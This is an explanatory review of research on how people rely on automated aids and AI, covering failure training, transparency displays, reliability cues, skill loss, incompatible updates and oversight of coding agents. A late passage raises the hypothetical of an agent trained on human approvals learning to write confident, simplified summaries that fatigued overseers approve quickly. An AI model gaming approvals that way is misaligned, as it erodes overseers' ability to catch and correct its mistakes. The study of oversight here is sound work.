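*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a companion experiment with a different kind of failure. In it, 24 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. They first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand, then trained with an aid that sounded alarms for faults and diagnosed them. For half of the students, the aid detected all ten faults in training. For the other half, it missed two, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how many faults they had caught. Again, everyone was warned that the aid might fail.

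In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice. The first group had apparently learned from one missed alarm what the second had learned in training, but an operator might first experience a missed alarm in a real emergency.

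Training with missed alarms did not reduce the other kind of error, following a wrong diagnosis. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, about the same share in each group. Both groups had seen the aid miss two faults by then, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence. But the groups had also checked the aid's earlier diagnoses equally little, looking at about 60% of the readings needed to verify each one.

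The same research group had already found the reverse pattern in a 2006 experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe. Trainees who had received wrong diagnoses from the aid checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look at the instruments more often when the aid reported nothing. Bahner and colleagues take this as a good sign because it means operators can tell a system's functions apart and trust each one separately. For trainers, it also means a course has to include failures of every function that can fail.

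One failure may be enough to change how people use a function. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave a similar task to 88 engineering students, who had first completed two days of practice by hand and passed a required test. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before it failed again. Two of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

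The early failure also lowered people's trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking carefully as their trust returned, looking at an average of 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for people who had not experienced a failure. This difference lasted for the whole two hours, but a trust questionnaire at the end would not have detected it.

Checking more did not always help, because some people looked at the readings without taking them in. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had called up every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what the readings had shown. Three, for example, said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. Only one person knew that the evidence contradicted the aid's diagnosis and followed the diagnosis anyway.

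The rate at which people followed wrong advice ranged from 5% to 74% across these experiments, so only the comparisons within each experiment mean much. All the experiments also come from one research group and tested people soon after training. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes more pessimistically that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. Everyone in the experiments heard a warning and some still followed wrong advice, which fits the review's conclusion about instructions. The experiments suggest that encountering failures makes some errors less common, but errors persisted in all of them.

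### False expectations and settled habits

Experience can also correct a false idea of how reliable a system is, but it does not always do so. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, gave people an aid that was right 75% of the time, telling some that it was 90% reliable, some 75% and some 60%. At first, people expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, the 90% group's estimates no longer differed measurably from the aid's true reliability. The 60% group still underestimated the aid at the end of both a two-day and a four-day experiment.

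The delta rule alone cannot explain this, because it predicts that both mistakes will shrink at the same rate. Perhaps people who expected the aid to perform poorly paid more attention to its errors, or remembered them better.

The false statements had little effect on behaviour. The groups used the aid about equally, and their use generally stayed level or increased with experience. But the participants had the aid in front of them throughout, and pessimistic statements may do more harm when people can decline to use a system at all, like the drivers who lost interest after watching a video about 41 limitations.

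As operators use a system, they can also fall into a habit of accepting all of its output. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 university students 100 short trials in which they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred and looked for people in drone photos. They could see only one task at a time. An aid indicated whether the photos contained a person. The students learned how they had done after every trial, but nobody told them how reliable the aid was. It was right in 70% of trials with an alarm and 84% of trials without one.

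Schuler and Yang counted how often each student acted on the aid's verdict without looking at the photos. The table shows how many students did so more than 90% or less than 10% of the time.

| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always followed alarms without looking | 4 | 16 |
| Almost never followed alarms without looking | 19 | 15 |
| Almost always accepted silence without looking | 8 | 20 |
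| Almost never accepted silence without looking | 9 | 6 |

By the end, most students followed the aid blindly either almost always or almost never, but only the "almost always" group had grown. Schuler and Yang describe the "almost never" group as discarding the aid. That may be unfair to some of them, because a student who checked the photos after every alarm would count as never following it blindly.

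Given the prizes on offer, it made sense for students to rely on the aid when it gave no alarm. Checking the photos themselves in those cases could gain them at most 0.8 points per trial on average, and it took time away from the joystick task, which was worth up to ten points. Joystick scores rose by almost a third over the experiment, while detection scores hardly changed. But the aid missed 11 of the 32 people in the photos, and a student who never looked would have missed them too. In real surveillance, such misses could be disastrous. The students had prompt feedback and plenty of failures, and they learned what earned points. The penalty for each error in a training exercise, relative to the effort of checking, therefore has to roughly match the consequences on the job.

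### Where experience misleads

An operator of a general-purpose system sees only a tiny sample of what it can do and has to guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that guess in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

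For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, a statistical model could partly predict the change. A wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one, and seeing a model fail an easy question greatly lowered their estimate of its chances on a hard one.

Some of these inferences would be sensible about a person but were wrong about the model. Llama-2, a language model from Meta, worked out an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but got an almost identical puzzle wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would answer the second question correctly.

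A system can therefore gain abilities and become less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. If the user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, all its answers will be right. If the user concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

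To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them by how well people's expectations matched their answers:

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and *b* is an estimate of the chance people would give the model of answering correctly. A larger α puts more weight on the model's wrong answers, as a cautious user would. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who demands 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

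Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when the stakes are high, but the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is too small to be strong evidence for this. At the 99% setting, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61% on its own failures. The rescaling also removes the advantage of making fewer errors overall. A safer reading is that GPT-4's errors were about as hard to foresee as those of much weaker models. The estimates of *b* came from the statistical model, and current language models have long surpassed all eight models, so these particular failures are weak evidence about today's systems.

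Other research suggests that this habit of generalising is hard to lose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicting an AI's choices tended to assume that it would choose as people in general would, or as they themselves would. Those with more experience of such systems were not measurably better at predicting.

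*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether surprising errors put people off AI more than expected ones do. The study showed 577 people an AI's attempts at ten diagrams. The AI failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, but they did lower people's ratings of how useful AI was.

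People bid less for a chance to use the worse versions of the AI, but only slightly less. If the AI kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the version. Bids fell by only six cents between the best and worst versions, while the value fell by 20. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because people had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their own skill.

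Experience also goes out of date when a system changes, and a decline in accuracy can be hard to notice during everyday use. Suppose an AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. In 20 cases it will make four errors on average instead of two, but there is about a one in five chance that it will make no more than two. Even an operator who learned the outcome of every case could easily miss the decline.

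### A practice schedule

The schedule below is for a diagnostic aid that is wrong about once in 200 cases. None of the training experiments compared practice with a few failures to practice with many, so the schedule's numbers are starting points for a trainer to test. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) call human learning "understudied but promising" in the title of their paper on how people and AI work together.

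| Stage | What operators do | How often the aid fails |
|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | Find and fix faults without the aid until they pass a test | No aid |
| Demonstration | See each kind of failure, with the cue that reveals it | Once for each kind |
| Drill | Predict whether the aid is right, then check | About one case in five |
| Normal run | Do the whole job at its usual pace | At the real rate |

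Training should include failures of each function the automation performs, so an aid that detects and diagnoses faults should sometimes miss a fault and sometimes misdiagnose one. Trainers should prioritize failures that are dangerous and that operators will seldom meet in service. They should also include cases that look like failures but that the aid handles correctly, or operators will learn to reject anything unusual. The details of the situation matter too, since drivers who had encountered a sharp curve on a closed course improved mainly on another sharp curve.

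The drill needs a much higher failure rate than operators will meet in service, because at the real rate 50 practice cases would probably contain no failures. Bahner and colleagues used a rate of one in five for missed alarms. At least one failure should come early, as in Reichenbach's experiment, before operators get into the habit of accepting all of the aid's output.

After each case in the drill, the trainer should say whether the aid was right and which reading showed it. This matters most when an operator has missed a failure, because otherwise the operator will remember the case as a success. Before giving the answer, the trainer should sometimes ask what the readings were, to catch people who look at them without taking them in. The trainer should also tell operators when they rejected a correct diagnosis.

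A drill full of failures can teach operators to expect too many. Suppose a diagnostic aid is wrong in 20% of drill cases but only 0.5% of real ones, and a certain reading is four times as likely when the aid is wrong as when it is right. When that reading appears in the drill, there is a 50% chance that the aid is wrong. In service, the chance is about 2%, which may justify a quick check but not rejecting the diagnosis. The trainer should state both failure rates before the drill starts, keep the drill clearly separate from normal work, and finish the course with the normal run. At the end, the trainer can ask operators how many failures they expect in their next 1,000 real cases. An operator who says 200 instead of five has learned the drill's failure rate and needs more time on normal runs.

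## Showing operators what the system is doing

A pilot can learn in training that choosing a new climb mode cancels the levelling off, but needs a display to see whether the autopilot is levelling off now. Displays can also remind operators of facts they have forgotten, so people may hope that a good display will make up for short training.

How well showing operators what the system is doing works depends on what the screen shows. A cruise control could show its state and next step ("Following car, about to brake"). It could give a reason ("Car ahead has slowed down"). Or it could show how reliable it currently is, such as by warning that something is blocking the radar.

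### What the system is doing now

Researchers use *transparency* to mean showing operators how a system works, but engineers also use the word to mean nearly the opposite. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish "seeing-into" transparency, which makes the automation visible, from "seeing-through" transparency, which makes it so unobtrusive that operators seem to act on the task directly. Hiding a fail-safe system can free operators to focus on other things. Skraaning and colleagues classify MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX as a seeing-through design, and cite emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that this was deliberate.

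Some of the most realistic tests of seeing-into transparency come from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scope plant simulator.

The first two experiments dealt with small automatic devices throughout the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) defines these devices. Interlocks block an action when it would be dangerous. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep values within their operating range, and protections do the same for values critical to safety. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence. An operator who tries to start a pump and sees nothing happen may not know whether the pump has failed or an interlock is blocking it. Showing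 crews what these devices were doing appeared to improve their performance in both experiments.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out the steps of the plant's operating procedures itself, and dedicated displays showed its activity. The benefit did not appear this time. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to automation that acts as an agent.

The reason for the difference is unclear because the experiments differed in several ways. Crews already know their procedures, so a display of the current step may have given them little new information, whereas an interlock can act without anyone noticing. The separate displays may also have been a problem. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found that results varied with how far designers had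 built the information into the displays people used for their main task.

Across those experiments, transparency tended to improve people's performance and awareness of the situation without adding to their workload, at least when they were supervising a system or responding to its proposals. But about half of the experiments used military settings, and only one used a nuclear setting.

Eight of the 17 experiments used a model with three levels of information. In one, the first level of the display for a robotic squad member showed the robot's current resources, the second showed its priorities, and the third showed how its plan would affect its resources later. Skraaning and colleagues found the evidence for this model less convincing. Adding levels only sometimes improved performance, and designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, so the experiments did not all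 test the same thing.

Displaying the system's state also doesn't help much if the operator doesn't know what that state implies. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty showed that it was in its fallback mode for most of the voyage, but an officer who noticed this would still have needed to know that the position alarm was useless in that mode. Designers can reduce what operators have to learn by displaying both the mode and its consequence, such as "position alarm not working" on the ship or "no altitude limit" on the MD-88.

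### Reasons that persuade

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether an AI could prevent over-reliance by explaining its answers, as many researchers had hoped. Participants classified reviews as positive or negative and answered the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and did not improve their results. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues cite this work as an example of the "white-box paradox", in which an explanation makes wrong advice look reliable.

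An explanation helps people judge an answer only if explanations of right and wrong answers differ in some way they can detect. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its answers, right or wrong. A convincing explanation is then no evidence at all, and the chance that the answer is right remains 70%. But a reader might assume that only 30% of wrong answers would come with a convincing explanation, which may be reasonable for a human expert. On that assumption, the chance would be

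$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 87.5\%.$$

The reader has become more confident without learning anything about the answer.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see.

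The study compared the models' own probabilities with the estimates of people who read ordinary explanations. Each was scored by the chance that a random right answer had a higher estimate than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that people did not get from the explanations.

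In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length and how sure they sounded. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The extra length raised people's trust but not their scores, which were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overrode a model on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. In a long explanation, an expert might find a flaw that these participants could not.

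The phrases about confidence were more useful. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's own probability, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the people's own final answers were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell someone the right one, so the warning would be more useful to an operator who can look the answer up, ask a colleague or stop the process.

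Newer experiments also find that explanations add little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of visual puzzles alone and 53.5% to 60.5% with an AI. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no measurable difference. Judging from the reported statistics, each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

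Retrieved passages, like explanations, can make people too confident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) gave people explanations from a language model, retrieved passages or both to help them check facts. Even when people reached the wrong verdict, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was lower with explanations alone than with retrieved passages.

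Reasons are most useful when an operator can check them quickly. A program that summarises a patient's records could link each dose to the prescription it came from, so that a doctor can compare the two. A paragraph explaining why the dose is appropriate would take longer to read and might be just as fluent if the dose were wrong. Some reasons don't need to be displayed because operators can learn them in advance, as in the ship simulator study by Pharmer and colleagues.

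### Signs of reliability

Showing how likely a system is to be right can also help operators decide when to check it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways for an AI to do this in a study of 272 people. Participants saw facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on ten cases and then judged 40 for a bonus, learning after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

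One group of participants saw how accurate the AI had been for similar people. The researchers trained a second program on the AI's mistakes and used it to sort people into groups. The display then showed how often the AI had been right about people in the relevant group. This in effect gave participants a rough guide to the AI's error boundary, so they didn't have to learn it themselves.

| What people saw | Average score |
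|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. They also scored two or three points higher than the group that knew only the overall accuracy, but those differences could be due to chance.

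Telling people the AI's overall accuracy raised their odds of agreeing with it by about a third, both when it was right and when it was wrong, although the increase for wrong predictions was not statistically significant. We would expect this if people simply trusted the AI more. Showing the AI's confidence and showing its accuracy for similar people each roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with right predictions, but neither measurably changed how often people agreed with wrong ones overall.

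*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers and a new co-author, applies these results to medicine and recommends showing doctors how accurate a system has been on similar cases. Those results give no reason to prefer this to a confidence score, since the two did about equally well. But similar-case accuracy may be easier to interpret, because it reports what happened in past cases.

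People who saw this information did not report understanding the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn how far to trust a system through exposure to it rather than through explanation. The study did not test this, because every group saw the same number of cases and received the same feedback. People's ratings of their own understanding are also a poor guide to what they know. A simpler possibility is that people used the number on the screen without learning where the AI failed, in which case the benefit would disappear if the number were removed.

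In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warning cues on physicians. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light.

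Under the trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light's color depended on the average confidence that three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave each recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, given that planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points in the team's earlier trial. The same physicians saw both cues, so the trial can't separate their effects. Behzad's results suggest that the traffic light helped, since showing overall accuracy alone had little effect.

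A weakness of the rule for the light is that it compares the models' reported confidence with how often ChatGPT has been right. If the benchmark accuracy were 85% and the models usually reported 95% confidence, the light would almost never turn red.

### When the cue is wrong

A reliability cue is another automated system, and operators can over-rely on it too. Behzad and colleagues tested this. In half of the cases where the AI was wrong, the cue was misleadingly high, with a confidence or similar-case accuracy above 80%. In the other half, the figure was below 80%.

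The cues moved people's errors from some cases to others. When the cue was low, the odds of agreeing with the wrong prediction were about 40% lower in both groups than among people who saw only the prediction. When the cue was misleading, the odds were 2.8 times as high as with the prediction alone for people who saw the AI's confidence, and 1.9 times as high for those who saw its accuracy for similar people. When the AI was wrong but confident, seeing similar-case accuracy made people more likely to accept its mistakes than seeing no cue, although Gurney and colleagues describe this cue as especially valuable in those cases. It may have done less harm than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

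Misleading cues can also make people reject good advice. Fregosi and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. A label showed the AI's confidence as high, medium or low. When the label matched the advice (high for right answers and low for wrong ones), people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice. When the label was reversed, accuracy rose by 2 points. People who started with a wrong answer mostly kept it if the AI's right answer had a low-confidence label. Every participant saw the same label on the same puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

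A cue is especially likely to mislead when it shares the system's weaknesses, as the position alarm on the Royal Majesty did. Language models trained on similar text may give the same wrong diagnosis, and the light would then be green. Qazi and colleagues planted the errors in their study, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors that models make on their own. A better cue would draw on independent evidence, such as a laboratory result or the outcomes of past cases.

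Whether a cue does harm also depends on what operators stop doing once they have it. Suppose a system produces 100 wrong outputs among many right ones. Without a cue, an operator who reads every output catches half of the errors. With a warning light that comes on for 70 of the 100, the operator checks those 70 closely and catches 90% of them. The table shows how many errors the operator catches in total, before and after a system update that reduces the number of errors the light flags from 70 to 40.

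| | Light comes on for 70 errors | Light comes on for 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| No light, reads everything | 50 | 50 |
| Checks only where the light is on | 63 | 36 |
| Checks those and reads the rest as before | 78 | 66 |

An operator who reads only the flagged outputs does better than with no light until the light deteriorates, and then does worse. An operator who also reads the unflagged outputs is better off in both cases. These figures assume that the errors the light misses are as easy to spot as the ones it flags, but they may be harder.

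*Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes a computerised procedure system for nuclear operators that checks each step and shows a green tick if the plant meets the condition or a red cross if it does not. Operators without licences noticed when the researchers made the system show false crosses, but not when it showed false ticks. A cross gives operators a reason to look at the instruments, whereas after a tick they are likely to move on to the next step.

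In a follow-up study at a power plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and did not have this problem. The plant's control room rules required this, and the crew had trained in it. The two studies differed in more than training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Checking every tick also takes time, and Bye cites other research in which such confirmation tasks increased the shift supervisor's workload.

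Training should therefore cover the cue light as well as the system. Operators need to know what the light measures, which failures it cannot detect and what to do when it comes on. In practice sessions, the light should sometimes be green for a wrong output and red for a right one, since trainees in Bahner's experiments who met only one kind of failure did not become more careful about others. Operators can also form their own view before looking at the light, at least when a mistake would be serious.

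None of these studies later removed the cue to see whether people's judgement had improved or weakened. Researchers could find out by giving one group a reliable traffic-light cue for several weeks and another group no cue, then testing both groups without it.

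## Supervising operators after training

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours or days and tested people who were new to the system. Operators at work may use the same system for years. During that time they forget things, form habits and see the system change.

### Watching signallers at work

Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson (2018) observed experienced signallers working with Automated Route Setting (ARS) in British railway signalling centres. ARS uses the timetable to set each train's route and decides which train goes first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict it. They can switch ARS off, but more often they block it on one section of track or set a route themselves before it does.

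A researcher watched 21 signallers at eight workstations over 24 sessions, each from 4:30 to 6 pm, and recorded their activity every five seconds. The main categories were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating and "quiet time", which included chatting and making tea. All the signallers had used ARS for at least five years. They also rated 19 statements about it, such as "I understand how ARS works".

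Signallers spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, with a range of 1% to 19%. The share varied widely even between signallers working at the same desk at the same time of day, with nearly the same trains. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation when trains were running smoothly, behaved very differently on the two days. A supervisor should therefore not judge anyone's habits from a single visit.

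The researchers ranked the signallers within each workstation to allow for differences between workstations. They compared the eight who intervened relatively little with the five who intervened relatively often. The groups differed significantly on seven of the 19 statements. Those who intervened less were more likely to agree that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and they trusted it more overall. Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to find ARS easy to understand.

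The groups differed on understanding more often than on any other dimension of trust in the questionnaire. They never differed in their ratings of ARS's competence, although laboratory studies had usually found reliability and competence to matter most.

The signallers were experts doing their real job, which makes the study a useful check on laboratory work. But it cannot show that understanding led to better reliance, because nobody judged whether each intervention was right. The researchers count interventions as disuse, but the signallers thought ARS coped badly with disruption, so one who stepped in early may have prevented a delay. Those who left ARS alone may have been relying on it appropriately, or they may have been complacent, a risk the researchers also raise.

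The signallers rated their own understanding, which people do poorly. Reliance could also lead to understanding rather than the other way around, because a signaller who lets ARS run sees what it decides, while one who always sets the route first never finds out what ARS would have done. Signallers may also leave ARS alone and rate it highly on every question simply because they like it.

The statistical evidence is also limited. The study compared answers to 19 statements with three kinds of activity (monitoring, intervening and quiet time), and about three of these 57 comparisons would look significant by chance. Nine were significant, but they are not separate pieces of evidence because one person's answers tend to be related. A stronger study would teach a randomly chosen half of the signallers why ARS makes its decisions, then ask experts to judge everyone's interventions.

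### Loss of practice

Bainbridge warned that skills fade without use, and that an operator who can no longer do a job will struggle to judge whether a system has done it properly. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this warning to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They are especially concerned about newcomers, who may never learn a job if an agent does it from the start. Experienced people can also rely too much on an agent when they work slightly outside their expertise, for example when a software developer uses one to write code in an unfamiliar language.

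One recommendation is that operators regularly do the underlying task without AI. A radiologist, for example, could read some scans each week without the diagnostic program. This preserves the skill of reading scans, but the radiologist also needs practice with the program's rare errors to retain knowledge of where it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and did not measure any loss of skill. Some of the evidence they cite is only loosely related to oversight. For example, one early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they would miss more of an agent's mistakes.

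### When an update moves the errors

An operator's knowledge can also become wrong when the developer changes the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its advice about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the program with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make mistakes that the old version would not have caused.

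They measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

Suppose the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 930, but the new one gets wrong 40 of the 900 that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
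|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6%, but 40 of the new version's 70 errors are in cases where operators had learned to rely on the system.

The update therefore affects operators differently, and those who understood the old version best have the most to relearn. An operator who accepts every output now lets through 70 errors instead of 100. An operator who had learned exactly where the old version failed used to check those 100 cases and caught every error. If this operator keeps checking the same cases, 40 errors now get past, and 70 of the 100 checks are unnecessary.

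Bansal and colleagues tested this with their factory game. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised the accuracy of Marvin, the game's AI, from 80% to 85%. Some players received a compatible update, which removed errors without adding any, and their scores improved. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. Other players received an update that introduced new errors, and they did worse than players whose AI had not changed.

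Ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions performed better, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. A program trained on 200 examples is crude, so updates to a mature product would probably be more compatible.

Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the new version during training for errors that the old version did not make. In the researchers' tests, this improved compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point the loss grew. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) looks for a better trade-off by considering which cases each user has already seen.

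After an update, a supervisor can find new errors by rerunning past cases. These errors matter most in cases that operators usually accept without checking. If 40 cases now fail that didn't before, and operators already check 30 of them, they need to hear about the other ten first.

### Agents that act faster than people can check

Some operators cannot keep up with a system even if they know it well. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check one action by an AI agent, and supervises five agents that each take 200 actions an hour. The operator can check only 120 of the 1,000 actions each hour, or 12%. Intervening afterwards is not always an alternative, because emergency stops and rollbacks may fail with agents and some actions are impossible to undo (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

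Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make this worse. The person using an agent usually also has to oversee it, approving a long series of requests while trying to get work done. After a while, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. They also take shortcuts because the agent produces more text than they can read. Experienced developers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. As users lose track of the work, they become less able to step in.

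They also describe a possible feedback loop in which an agent trained on people's approvals learns to write confident, simplified summaries that tired people approve quickly. This could happen even if nobody intended it.

Their argument combines fatigue and skill loss, which need different remedies. Rest can relieve the fatigue that builds up within a shift, but only practice can restore skills that fade over months. Breaks may therefore improve work in the last hour of a shift while staff continue to forget how to do the job.

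People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Supervising agents is probably harder, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. But this difference does not show that people will fail to adapt.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People supervise Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users do this more often. Blockchain News reported that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in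 about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before handing back to the user.

These figures alone do not show that oversight improved, though they could mean that experienced users have stopped wasting attention on routine approvals and learned when to step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that these users interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

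Operators who turn off approval requests would interrupt the agent more often even if their judgement stayed the same. When they approved every action, they could stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they seldom needed to interrupt. Without the requests, they can stop the agent only by interrupting it.

The rates also do not account for how often the agent went wrong. Suppose it makes a serious mistake in 10% of turns for new users, who give it easy work, and in 20% of turns for experienced users, who give it harder work. Even if every interruption stopped a serious mistake, in every 100 turns new users would catch 5 out of 10 and experienced users 9 out of 20. The experienced users would interrupt almost twice as often but catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

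The most experienced users are probably unusual. The approval data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged nearly five a day. People who dislike working with an agent would have dropped out long before. Anthropic cautions that part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026).

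A high approval rate is hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests. If only one request in 100 were harmful, a perfect overseer would approve 99%. To compare two methods of oversight, researchers would have to measure what share of harmful actions people stop with each.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. It recommends asking for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Organisations can then relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable.

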